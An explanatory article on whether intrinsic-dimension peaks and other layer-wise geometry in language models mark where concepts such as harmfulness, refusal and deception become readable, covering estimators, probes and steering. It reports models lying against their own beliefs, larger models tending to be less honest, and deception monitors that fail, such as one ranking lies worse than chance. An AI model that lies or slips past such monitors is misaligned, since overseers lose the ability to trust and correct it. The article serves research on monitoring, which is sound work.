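# Do sharp changes in a network's representations across its layers mark where safety-relevant concepts form?

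## What does it mean for a concept to form at some depth?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text through a series of steps called layers. Between one layer and the next, the model's working state is a set of vectors, each a list of up to several thousand numbers. Researchers can record these vectors and track how they change from the first layer to the last. At certain depths, some measures of the vectors' geometry rise or fall steeply over a few adjacent layers. This change is called a depth transition. At some depth, simple classifiers applied to these vectors also begin to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or lies from honest answers. If the two kinds of change happened at the same depth, researchers could use the geometry to decide where in the network to look for concepts that matter to safety.

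### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model gives each token a starting vector. Every layer then updates each token's vector in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the result. Both steps add to the vector and leave what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, write the update for layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

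$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The running sum $h_\ell$, called the residual stream, is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, so layer 25 can still read what layer 5 added. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, makes models with different numbers of layers comparable. For example, layer 16 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.5.

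Most studies follow only the vector of the last token. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token's vector is the only one with information about the whole input, as *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) points out. The model also computes the next token from this vector alone. In chat models, the software wraps the user's message in a template, so the last token of the prompt is usually a formatting marker and the last word of the request comes a few tokens earlier.

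All of this happens in a trained model, within a single pass over a single input. Abrupt changes during training are a different phenomenon. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes the best-known case: in a set of 34 models, every one with more than one layer abruptly became better at using its context after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Researchers also dispute whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow or only seem to because of the metric. Both cases compare networks with different weights, whereas changes across depth occur between layers of one network whose weights stay fixed.

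### Measuring a concept at one layer

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a layer's vectors distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Six prompts and an invented layer with two-dimensional vectors are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Prompt | Label | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| How do I bake a cake? | harmless | (0, 4) |
| How do I prune roses? | harmless | (1, 0) |
| How do I kill the weeds in my lawn? | harmless | (5, 2) |
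| How do I read my neighbour's email? | harmful | (4, 1) |
| How do I forge a prescription? | harmful | (6, 4) |
| How do I build a bomb? | harmful | (8, 1) |

The harmless vectors average (2, 2) and the harmful ones (6, 2). The concept direction is the vector from the first average to the second, here (4, 0). Researchers often scale it to length 1, as Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, does:

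$$u^{(\ell)} = \frac{\bar h_+^{(\ell)} - \bar h_-^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \bar h_+^{(\ell)} - \bar h_-^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

where $\bar h_+^{(\ell)}$ is the average at layer $\ell$ with the concept and $\bar h_-^{(\ell)}$ the average without it. Projecting a prompt's vector onto this direction gives the prompt a score. In the example the score is simply the first coordinate: 0, 1 and 5 for the harmless prompts, 4, 6 and 8 for the harmful ones.

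AUROC measures how well such scores rank the prompts. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is the pair in which the lawn question outscores the email question, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. For example, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.12 for a lie detector on one set of lies.

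The separation curve needs no ranking. At each layer it gives the distance between the two averages, divided by the spread within the groups. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, defines it as

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_+^{(\ell)} - \bar h_-^{(\ell)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+^{(\ell)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-^{(\ell)}\right)}}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of a group's variances over all coordinates. The harmful prompts have a total variance of 7 and the harmless ones 11. Their mean is 9, its square root is 3, and the separation is 4/3.

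A linear probe classifies a vector by a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant, and it learns the weights from the labelled vectors. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, and an experiment may have only a few hundred prompts, so some weighting will fit almost any labelling of the training set, even a random one. A high training score is therefore weak evidence that the vectors encode the concept. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which the experimenter trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A concept is linearly accessible at a layer if a linear probe recovers it on new data more accurately than such controls.

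### Readable, settled, used

When researchers write that a concept "forms" at some layer, they can mean any of three events.

A concept may form in the sense that it becomes readable, so that a linear probe fails at one layer and succeeds a few layers later. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives a clear example, although its linear reader is the model's own output matrix and not a trained probe. For five families of questions, it reports zero accuracy in layers 0 to 15 and a sharp rise in layers 18 to 24. The depth at which a concept becomes readable depends on the reader, because the residual stream can contain information in a form that no linear reader picks up. On geography questions, the output matrix recovered only 28% of the answers, while a small nonlinear network recovered all of them.

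The concept direction may also settle, that is, stop changing from layer to layer. In the residual-stream equation, each layer adds an update to every vector, so the difference between the group averages changes by the difference between the average updates. Suppose the next layer in the example adds (−4, 4) to every harmful vector and nothing to the harmless ones. The averages are now (2, 6) and (2, 2), and the direction has turned by 90 degrees. A classifier fitted at the new layer ranks all nine pairs correctly, while the old one, which still scores by the first coordinate, falls to 0.5. The separation is 4/3 at both layers. Henry warns that the separation formula counts spread in every direction, including those unrelated to the concept, so two layers with equal separation can differ in how well a classifier does.

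In real models, a concept's direction rotates a great deal across layers. Henry followed 17 concepts in 29 models, divided each network into segments around the peaks of the separation curve, and compared the direction at the start of each segment with the direction at its end. The mean cosine similarity was 0.285, where 1 means no change and 0 means a right angle. Estimation noise alone would have left it near 0.97. It is much less clear that the direction then settles. Where layers remained after a segment, the mean cosine similarity between the segment's last layer and the next one was 0.83, but Henry did not measure whether the direction then held to the output. Each direction is also estimated separately at its own layer, so "rotation" here means a difference between estimates, not the tracked motion of one object. A typical concept had about two segments per model, so it is doubtful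 that every concept forms at a single depth.

Lastly, the model may begin to use the concept to produce its output. A probe cannot establish this, because information may remain in the residual stream without any later layer using it. To test for use, experimenters add the concept direction to the vectors, which is called steering, or remove it, and check whether the output changes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding a refusal direction to one chat model's vectors made it decline to list the health benefits of yoga.

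These events can happen at different depths because of the architecture. A layer can use only what earlier layers have written, so information must be present before a layer uses it, but it need not be in linear form because the MLPs are nonlinear. A concept's direction can keep changing for many layers after the first one where a newly trained probe succeeds. A probe may also perform best near the output, where little computation remains for an intervention to affect.

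*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap between the best layers for reading and steering emotions in three models that take text, sound and images. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni, probes trained on sound or images and tested on text did best at layer 27, the last one counting from 0, while steering worked best at layer 20. Steering towards joy at layer 27 had no more effect than adding a random vector. The paper reports a 26-fold difference in effect, but this overstates the role of depth because it compares steering at layer 27 alone with steering at four earlier layers together. Steering at layer 18 alone had a much smaller effect, with a confidence interval that just included zero. In one of the three models, the best layer for probing came before the best layer for steering. The best layers for reading and steering therefore seem to differ in these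 models, but neither consistently comes first.

### Harmfulness, refusal and deception in experiments

Harmfulness is a property of the request, and experimenters label each request by the dataset it came from. Arditi and colleagues drew 128 harmful instructions from published collections of dangerous requests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. At each layer, they took the difference between the network's average activations on the two sets.

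Refusal is a property of the reply, and the same team counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They used a separate classifier to judge whether the text was harmful. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) builds the contrast from the model's behaviour, subtracting the average activation over requests the model did not refuse from the average over those it did. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the averages can cover the whole reasoning trace instead of the end of the prompt.

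Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and few harmless ones, so comparing the two sets cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, separated the two by using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. The representations of these exceptions clustered with those of requests of the same harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, but with those of requests that got the same response at the last token of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The team then asked models whether a request such as making a cake could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction did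 not. A depth reported for "harmfulness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the token position and the contrast used to find it.

Deception is harder to label, since the same sentence can be a mistake or a lie. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may have the fact wrong. Or it may have the fact right but be speaking as an ignorant character in a story, or be trying to make the user book the wrong flight. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) calls the first case inaccuracy and defines lying as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it. It takes the belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to lie, and checks this by asking three times. The scenarios are designed to supply the intent, but the scoring does not test for it. The distinction between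 inaccuracy and lying matters because, across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

A lie in this sense need not be strategic. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. It compares a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play, which may only have learned that whining works, with a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is like the dog. Most labelled examples of AI deception come from instructions, role-play or training of this kind, so a probe that seems to detect deception at some layer may instead be detecting instruction-following, role-play or a trained response.

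### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that depth transitions and concept onsets fall in the same layers. Onset means the first layer at which the concept is linearly accessible, unless a study measures settling or use. Such overlap is easy to find when a transition is broad. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in intrinsic dimension (roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the vectors locally) that ran from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in most of their 32-layer models. A band that covers some 40% of a network will contain many onsets by chance.

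To test whether a transition predicts where a concept becomes readable, a researcher would have to find the transition using ordinary text without labels, name the layer, and only then train the probe. The predictions would have to hold for new models and concepts, and be more accurate than a simple rule such as "take the middle layer". Order parameters, single quantities that physicists use to tell one phase of a system from another, could also be used to find the transition without labels.

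The strongest version of the claim is that one computation produces both the geometric change and the concept's readability. Delaying or suppressing that computation should then shift both together. Even if the depth of the geometric change perfectly predicted the depth at which the concept becomes readable, that would not prove a common cause, since two unrelated processes can each occur at a consistent depth.

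For practical purposes, it would be enough if sharp changes predicted which layer a monitor should read. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and without such examples nobody can choose a monitor's layer by testing every layer and keeping the best. The choice of layer can be decisive. The detector with an AUROC of 0.12 read layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model, on cases in which the model denied knowing something it had been shown to know. A probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained in the same way at the middle layer ranked those lies well. But a good layer is not enough to make a monitor work. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the middle-layer probe caught none of those lies.

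## How is the dimension of a layer's representations measured?

Many models with about 7 billion parameters represent each token at each layer by a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vectors that real text produces may not vary freely in all 4,096 coordinates. Similarly, each point on a sheet of paper rolled into a loose spiral has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers, the distance along the sheet and the distance across it, are enough to locate it. The sheet's intrinsic dimension is therefore 2. Rolling the sheet doesn't change its intrinsic dimension, because any small patch is still nearly flat.

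Researchers treat a layer's vectors as points on a curved surface, called a manifold, and estimate how many coordinates are needed to locate a point on it. Some methods use the distances between neighbouring points, and others use the variance of the whole set. Two such estimates can differ by a factor of 25 or more on the same data, so a sharp change across layers in one measure may not appear in another.

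### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions, so doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 4 in two dimensions and by about a million in twenty. A point's second-nearest neighbour is therefore only slightly farther away than its nearest one when the dimension is high. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) used this to build an estimator called TwoNN, for "two nearest neighbours", in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*.

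Suppose that points fall at random, with constant density, on a surface of dimension $d$. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from one point to its first and second neighbours, and let $\omega_d$ be the volume of a ball of radius 1. The ball that reaches the first neighbour and the shell between the first and the second have volumes

$$v_1 = \omega_d r_1^d, \qquad v_2 = \omega_d\,(r_2^d - r_1^d)$$

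These volumes behave like the waiting times between random events: they are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The chance that $v_2$ is more than $R$ times $v_1$ is then $1/(1+R)$, whatever the density. With $\mu = r_2/r_1$, the ratio $v_2/v_1$ equals $\mu^d - 1$. Substituting this for $R$ shows that the distance ratio exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so its density is

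$$f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \geq 1$$

For $N$ points with independent ratios, the log-likelihood is $N \ln d - (d+1)\sum_i \ln \mu_i$. Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the estimate:

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

The dimension is 1 divided by the average of $\ln\mu$. If a point's two nearest neighbours lie at distances 10 and 10.5, then $\ln\mu = \ln 1.05 \approx 0.049$, which corresponds to a dimension of about 20. On a flat sheet, which has dimension 2, the average of $\ln\mu$ would be 0.5, so a point whose nearest neighbour is at distance 10 would typically have its second-nearest at about 16.5.

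A single point gives a poor estimate of the dimension, because $\ln\mu$ varies from point to point by as much as its mean. The estimate's relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of points, to about 1% for 10,000 points. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that replacing $N$ with $N-1$ removes a small bias, but this bias hardly matters with 10,000 points.

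Facco and colleagues fitted a straight line to the same distribution instead of using the formula. For 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet, they estimated a dimension of 2.01. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many outlying points, the fit gave 6.05 with all the points included and 22.16 after they discarded the 10% with the largest ratios. The method's main advantage over those that use larger neighbourhoods is that it needs roughly constant density only as far as the second neighbour.

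### Choosing the scale

When data are noisy, small neighbourhoods can make the estimated dimension too high, because noise makes up more of the distance between close points. Facco and colleagues showed this with a flat plane to which they added slight noise in 20 other directions. TwoNN gave an estimate of 2 with about 1,000 points, but the estimate rose when they used more points, which brought neighbours closer together.

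They proposed computing the estimate on random subsets of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. For 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, the estimate was stable at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images and higher for the full set.

Discarding data wastes information, however. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, kept all the points and used more distant neighbours. Their estimator, GRIDE, is usually applied to the ratio of the distances to neighbours number $2k$ and number $k$. Under the same assumptions as before, this ratio has density

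$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}}$$

where $B(k,k)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $k=1$ the formula reduces to TwoNN. For larger $k$ no simple expression gives the best $d$, so a computer searches for the value with the highest likelihood.

In one test, the team generated 5,000 points on a noisy spiral whose coordinates all depended on a single number, so the true dimension was 1. TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.99. GRIDE gave 2.70 with neighbours 100 and 200, 1.56 with neighbours 250 and 500, and 0.997 with neighbours 750 and 1,500. The example somewhat favours GRIDE, because in the same paper very wide neighbourhoods also pushed the estimates for cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions incorrectly towards 1.

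Estimates from wide neighbourhoods are affected by the surface's curvature, edges and differences in density, while estimates from narrow ones are dominated by noise. A plateau in the estimate between these extremes suggests that neither problem is controlling it. Cheng and colleagues looked for a plateau by eye for each combination of model and text collection, doubling $k$ at each step, and chose values from 16 to 128 for ordinary text. They used the same $k$ at every layer, which prevents the effect of changing $k$ from being mistaken for a change across depth. Halving or doubling $k$ left the shape of their curves much the same.

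### Counting directions of variance

Other measures start from the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, give the standard definitions of two summaries. The participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

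The effective rank uses each direction's share of the total variance, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$R_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If 100 directions have equal variance, both measures equal 100. They differ when the variances are unequal. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and 99 others are 1. The sum is 199 and the sum of squares is 10,099, so the participation ratio is 39,601/10,099, or about 3.9. The entropy of the shares is 2.98, so the effective rank is about 20, although the points still vary independently in all 100 directions. The participation ratio is lower because squaring gives the large eigenvalue far more weight than the entropy does.

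Curvature can cause the opposite error. An example is the curve with the 100 coordinates $\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t$ and so on, up to $\cos 50t, \sin 50t$. A single number, $t$, determines each point on it, but when $t$ is spread evenly around the circle, all 100 coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated.

| | One eigenvalue of 100, 99 of 1 | Winding curve |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 100 |
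| Effective rank | 20 | 100 |
| Entropy of the variance shares | 2.98 | 4.61 |
| True dimension | 100 | 1 |

Matrix entropy is the same entropy without the exponential, but researchers often apply it to a different object. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, take the tokens of one prompt as the rows of a matrix $X$. From its singular values $\sigma_j$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, they compute

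$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

This entropy measures how the tokens within a prompt differ, whereas a covariance over last tokens measures how prompts differ. The formula also doesn't subtract the mean vector, so a large component shared by all the tokens counts as one dominant direction and can make the entropy very low. A single token with a huge norm can have the same effect.

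### Do neighbours stay neighbours?

A layer could rearrange all its points without changing their dimension. To detect such a rearrangement, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. For each point $i$, they found its nearest neighbour $j$ at layer $A$ and then looked up the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ at layer $B$. A rank of 1 means that $j$ is still the nearest. The imbalance is the average of these ranks, multiplied by $2/N$:

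$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij} = 1} r^B_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is a rank, not a distance. If every point's nearest neighbour in one layer is also its nearest in the other, the imbalance is $2/N$, which is practically zero. If the two layers are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the imbalance is about 1. With 10,000 points, an average rank of 500 gives an imbalance of 0.1, the threshold below which Cheng and colleagues counted one layer as containing most of another's information.

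The imbalance $\Delta$ depends on the order of the layers. Suppose that layer $A$ keeps both the topic and the tone of each text, and layer $B$ keeps only the topic. Texts that are neighbours at $A$ have similar topics, so they are also close at $B$, and $\Delta(A \to B)$ is small. Neighbours at $B$ may differ widely in tone, so $\Delta(B \to A)$ is larger. Because the measure uses ranks, scaling the whole cloud of points doesn't change it, and it can compare layers of different dimension. It doesn't show what changed, so two layers with a high imbalance might differ in how they represent a concept that matters to safety, or only in how they represent the length of the text.

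### What distorts the estimates

Estimates of dimension depend on sample size as well as the true dimension. If 10,000 points fill a cube with sides of length 1, the typical spacing between them is about 0.01 in two dimensions but 0.63 in twenty, so even neighbouring points are far apart. Keeping the spacing at 0.01 in twenty dimensions would take $10^{40}$ points. Denti and colleagues conclude that with a fixed sample, estimates for high-dimensional data are best treated as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN and a related estimator on surfaces of known dimension and found that the underestimate grew drastically as the true dimension increased. A real rise in dimension from one layer to the next could therefore look much smaller than it is.

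Edges also affect the estimate, because a point near an edge has neighbours mainly on one side. The share of a cube's volume that lies within 5% of a side's length from its surface rises from 19% in two dimensions to 88% in twenty. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes a systematic underestimate to these edge effects, but Facco and colleagues reported an overestimate for cubes and bell-shaped clouds. Shape alone can turn an overestimate into an underestimate. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), estimators based on neighbour distances settled above the true value on one six-dimensional surface and below it on another, with 2,500 evenly spread points on each.

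Text is unlikely to be evenly spread, because some topics and phrasings are far more common than others. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found that uneven sampling made estimators underestimate the dimension of high-dimensional spheres and balls significantly more. TwoNN was among the best methods, but it too failed when the dimension was high. With added noise, TwoNN's error changed from negative to positive as the sample grew, so at some sample size the estimate can look right only because two errors cancel. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes a method that addresses uneven density by choosing a separate neighbourhood size for each point.

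*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio is highly biased when the sample is small. For 4,096 independent directions of equal variance, the true participation ratio is 4,096, but a sample of 1,000 points gives about 800 and one of 128 gives about 124. The paper's corrected estimator recovered the known dimension of synthetic data, and its results for activations from a language model did not depend on the sample size.

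Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. In the example with eigenvalues of 100 and 1, adding a variance of only 0.1 in each of 4,096 directions raises it from 3.9 to 36. This matters when researchers average each token's vectors over a limited number of contexts, because each average then contains some random error. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the variance causing this error differed by a factor of 700 between the training runs it compared, and was higher in better models. The paper corrects for this error by splitting the contexts into two halves and measuring only the variation that both halves share.

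#### Can the true dimension rise at all?

Schulte and Rügamer make a more fundamental objection. They define dimension at a point $x$ by the probability $P(x,r)$ of finding another point within distance $r$:

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\ln P(x,r)}{\ln r}$$

On a sheet, $P$ is proportional to $r^2$ for small $r$, so the limit is 2. They then prove that a map cannot raise this limit if it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor. Most network layers satisfy this condition, at least for inputs of bounded size. But the estimated dimension increases in the early layers of many networks, so they conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because there are only countably many possible prompts and isolated points have dimension zero.

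The proof is sound, but it concerns the limit of vanishing distance, whereas every estimator works at finite distances. Suppose a sheet is 0.001 thick and the sampled points lie 0.1 apart. TwoNN gives a dimension of about 2, although the strict answer is 3. If a layer makes the sheet a thousand times thicker, the strict answer stays at 3 and the estimate rises towards it, because the layer has enlarged an existing coordinate that was negligible before. Facco and colleagues aimed to measure this practical kind of dimension, the number of "soft" directions along which a dataset varies appreciably.

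The argument about stretching is also incomplete when researchers follow only the last token. Because of attention, that token's next vector depends on other tokens' vectors as well as its own. The theorem limits the dimension of all the tokens' vectors taken together, but the dimension of the last token's vectors can still grow.

Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 passages from Wikipedia through three language models and found that in the early layers, a point's near and far neighbours moved away from it by similar amounts. This raises the estimated dimension. For example, neighbours at distances 1 and 1.5 give an estimate of about 2.5, and adding 9 to both distances raises it to about 20. The estimates also rose and fell with the entropy of the variance shares, so Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading a dimension curve as a description of how variance is spread over directions. The winding curve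 shows that the dimension and the entropy can differ completely, but their similarity in these models is a good reason to plot both.

#### Which tokens, and which prompts?

The choice of token can by itself make the measured dimension rise. If every chat prompt ends with the same formatting marker, the last-token vectors are identical before the first layer, so they form a single point, which has dimension zero. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens, which differ between prompts, so the dimension rises whether or not the model is forming an abstract concept.

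Averaging over all the tokens of a prompt avoids this starting point, but it weakens features that vary from word to word and keeps those that the whole prompt shares. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and linked the processing of meaning to a fall in dimension. Cheng and colleagues later linked it to a rise, and they suggest that the averaging may partly explain the difference.

The result also depends on the texts, so a dimension is a property of a layer together with a set of inputs. In all five models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the dimension was lower for a collection of novels than for Wikipedia or a broad mixture of documents. This is a problem for safety research, where labelled sets are often small and narrow. With 128 harmful prompts and $k = 32$, GRIDE would compare each prompt's 32nd neighbour with its 64th, out of 127. That neighbourhood covers half the dataset,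 close to the extreme at which the estimates for cubes collapsed towards 1. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring dimension on 10,000 passages of general text at a time and training their probes on separate labelled datasets. As a result, their dimension curve and probe curve come from the same layers processing different inputs.

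## What does the dimension peak in language models mark?

Researchers found dimension peaks in image networks before they studied them in language models. In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues observed that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of networks that classify images. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues describe this peak as a boundary between earlier layers that remove low-level features such as brightness and later layers that extract the abstract concepts needed for classification. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues found two peaks in transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained to generate images. The layers between the peaks, where the dimension was lower, were rich in information about what the images showed. Their study also covered protein models, but it included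 only one language model, tested on one dataset.

### Five models and three collections of text

Cheng and colleagues then studied five language models from different developers: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. All five are 32-layer base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests. The team drew 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three collections: novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a broad mixture of documents. They estimated the dimension of the last-token vectors at every layer with the nearest-neighbour estimator GRIDE. They also tried passages of 128 tokens on two of the models and got very similar results.

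The estimated dimensions were on the order of 10, far below the 4,096 coordinates of each vector. In four of the models, the peak ran from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20, a relative depth of about 0.2 to 0.6. OPT's peak was later and narrower, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All the models had another rise near the output, which was usually smaller than the main peak but equally high in OLMo. The peak's edges depend partly on convention. Cheng and colleagues placed its end at the nearest inflection point after the maximum, where the fall begins to slow, and its beginning where the rising curve reaches the same height.

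Two controls suggest that the peak reflects something the models have learned. When the team shuffled the words in each collection, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Untrained models had no peak either, and in copies of Pythia saved during training, the peak was larger in later copies. So neither vocabulary nor architecture alone can explain the peak. Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters had similar peaks.

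The model also groups texts differently at the peak than in the first layer. Passages that are nearest neighbours in the peak layers tend to be far apart in the first layer. However, the nearest neighbours in one model's peak layers largely predict those in another's. Cheng and colleagues found such agreement between models outside the peaks as well.

The team trained small nonlinear probes on five tasks to find out what the peak layers encode. Two were to identify a sentence's length and whether it contains a particular word, which are surface features. Accuracy on these fell as the dimension rose, although information about individual words partly returned in later layers. The other three were to detect ungrammatical sentences, sentences that make no sense, and sentences whose events are in an implausible order. Accuracy on these generally levelled off within the peak and changed little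 after it.

Nonlinear probes can't show that information is linearly accessible. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) used linear probes on OPT and Pythia language models in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, and also found that features related to meaning were easiest to read around the dimension peak. In speech models, acoustic features were easiest to read in early layers and meaning in late layers, where the dimension was high.

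Better language models also tended to have earlier peaks. Cheng and colleagues measured each model's average surprisal, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, the peak tended to start earlier when surprisal was lower (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). The peak also tended to be higher when surprisal was lower, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that finishes analysing its input early has more layers left to refine its prediction. However, the 15 combinations involve only five models, so they are not independent and the p-values overstate the evidence.

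### How close is toxicity to a safety concept?

Cheng and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognise positive film reviews and toxic comments. In all five models, accuracy on both tasks levelled off within the dimension peak and stayed high in later layers.

Toxicity is the only concept in these experiments close to a safety concept, but it differs from harmfulness. A toxic comment often contains an insult or a slur, while a request for help building a bomb can be polite. The experiments didn't include lies, and they couldn't test refusal because the models weren't trained to refuse.

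The layer where a classifier's accuracy levels off also differs from the layer where the concept first becomes linearly accessible. For example, accuracy might reach 75% at layer 3 and level off at 90% at layer 10. Only layer 10 would lie in the peak, although the concept had been linearly accessible since layer 3.

The peak is also so wide that probes for many concepts would level off inside it by chance, which further weakens the match. OPT provides better evidence because its peak covers only about seven layers and comes much later. Its probes for grammar and meaning also levelled off later, which a rule such as "meaning appears a third of the way through" would not have predicted. But OPT is only one model, and someone designing a monitor from the peak's location alone would still have to choose among about seven layers.

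### Does every abstract feature appear at the peak?

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Two of these, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, were from families the earlier study had not covered. When they repeated the probes for grammar and meaning, the results were somewhat noisy, but accuracy tended to be highest within the peak. They call the peak a "useful rule-of-thumb" for locating this kind of processing.

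They then compared the dimension of matched sets of sentences. One set joined four clauses with "and", as in "Ann is dreaming and Tom is singing and ...", and the other nested them with "that", as in "Ann is dreaming that Tom is singing that ...". In most models the two curves coincided in the early layers and separated at the peak or just before it, and the nested sentences had the higher dimension from then on. In Qwen the curves separated much earlier. The gap was usually smaller with three clauses, and it was slight or absent with two.

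Two other contrasts behaved differently. Sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The potters that Sarah praised were waiting", had a higher dimension than sentences with the clause at the end, but mainly before the peak. After the peak, the difference disappeared or reversed. Sentences with an ambiguous clause, such as "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", had a slightly higher dimension at most depths, and this difference did not clearly change at the peak. So only one of the three contrasts emerged at the peak, although all three concern structure or meaning. A safety concept could likewise emerge before the peak or show no relation to it.

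Baroni and colleagues also tested whether the peak layers matter to the output. They removed one layer at a time, passed the previous layer's vectors straight to the next, and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing a layer within the peak changed the predictions for nested sentences especially often. In Qwen this effect came just after the peak, and in Gemma it was stronger for the sentences joined by "and". For the other two contrasts, no middle layer stood out. The test suggests that processing nested sentences depends on the peak layers. It doesn't show that the high dimension itself matters, because removing a layer removes everything the layer does.

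### Peak or valley?

Valeriani and colleagues linked meaning to the valley between two peaks, but Cheng and colleagues argue that language models first process meaning during the earlier peak. A safety researcher using the dimension curve to choose a layer would pick a different one depending on which account they followed.

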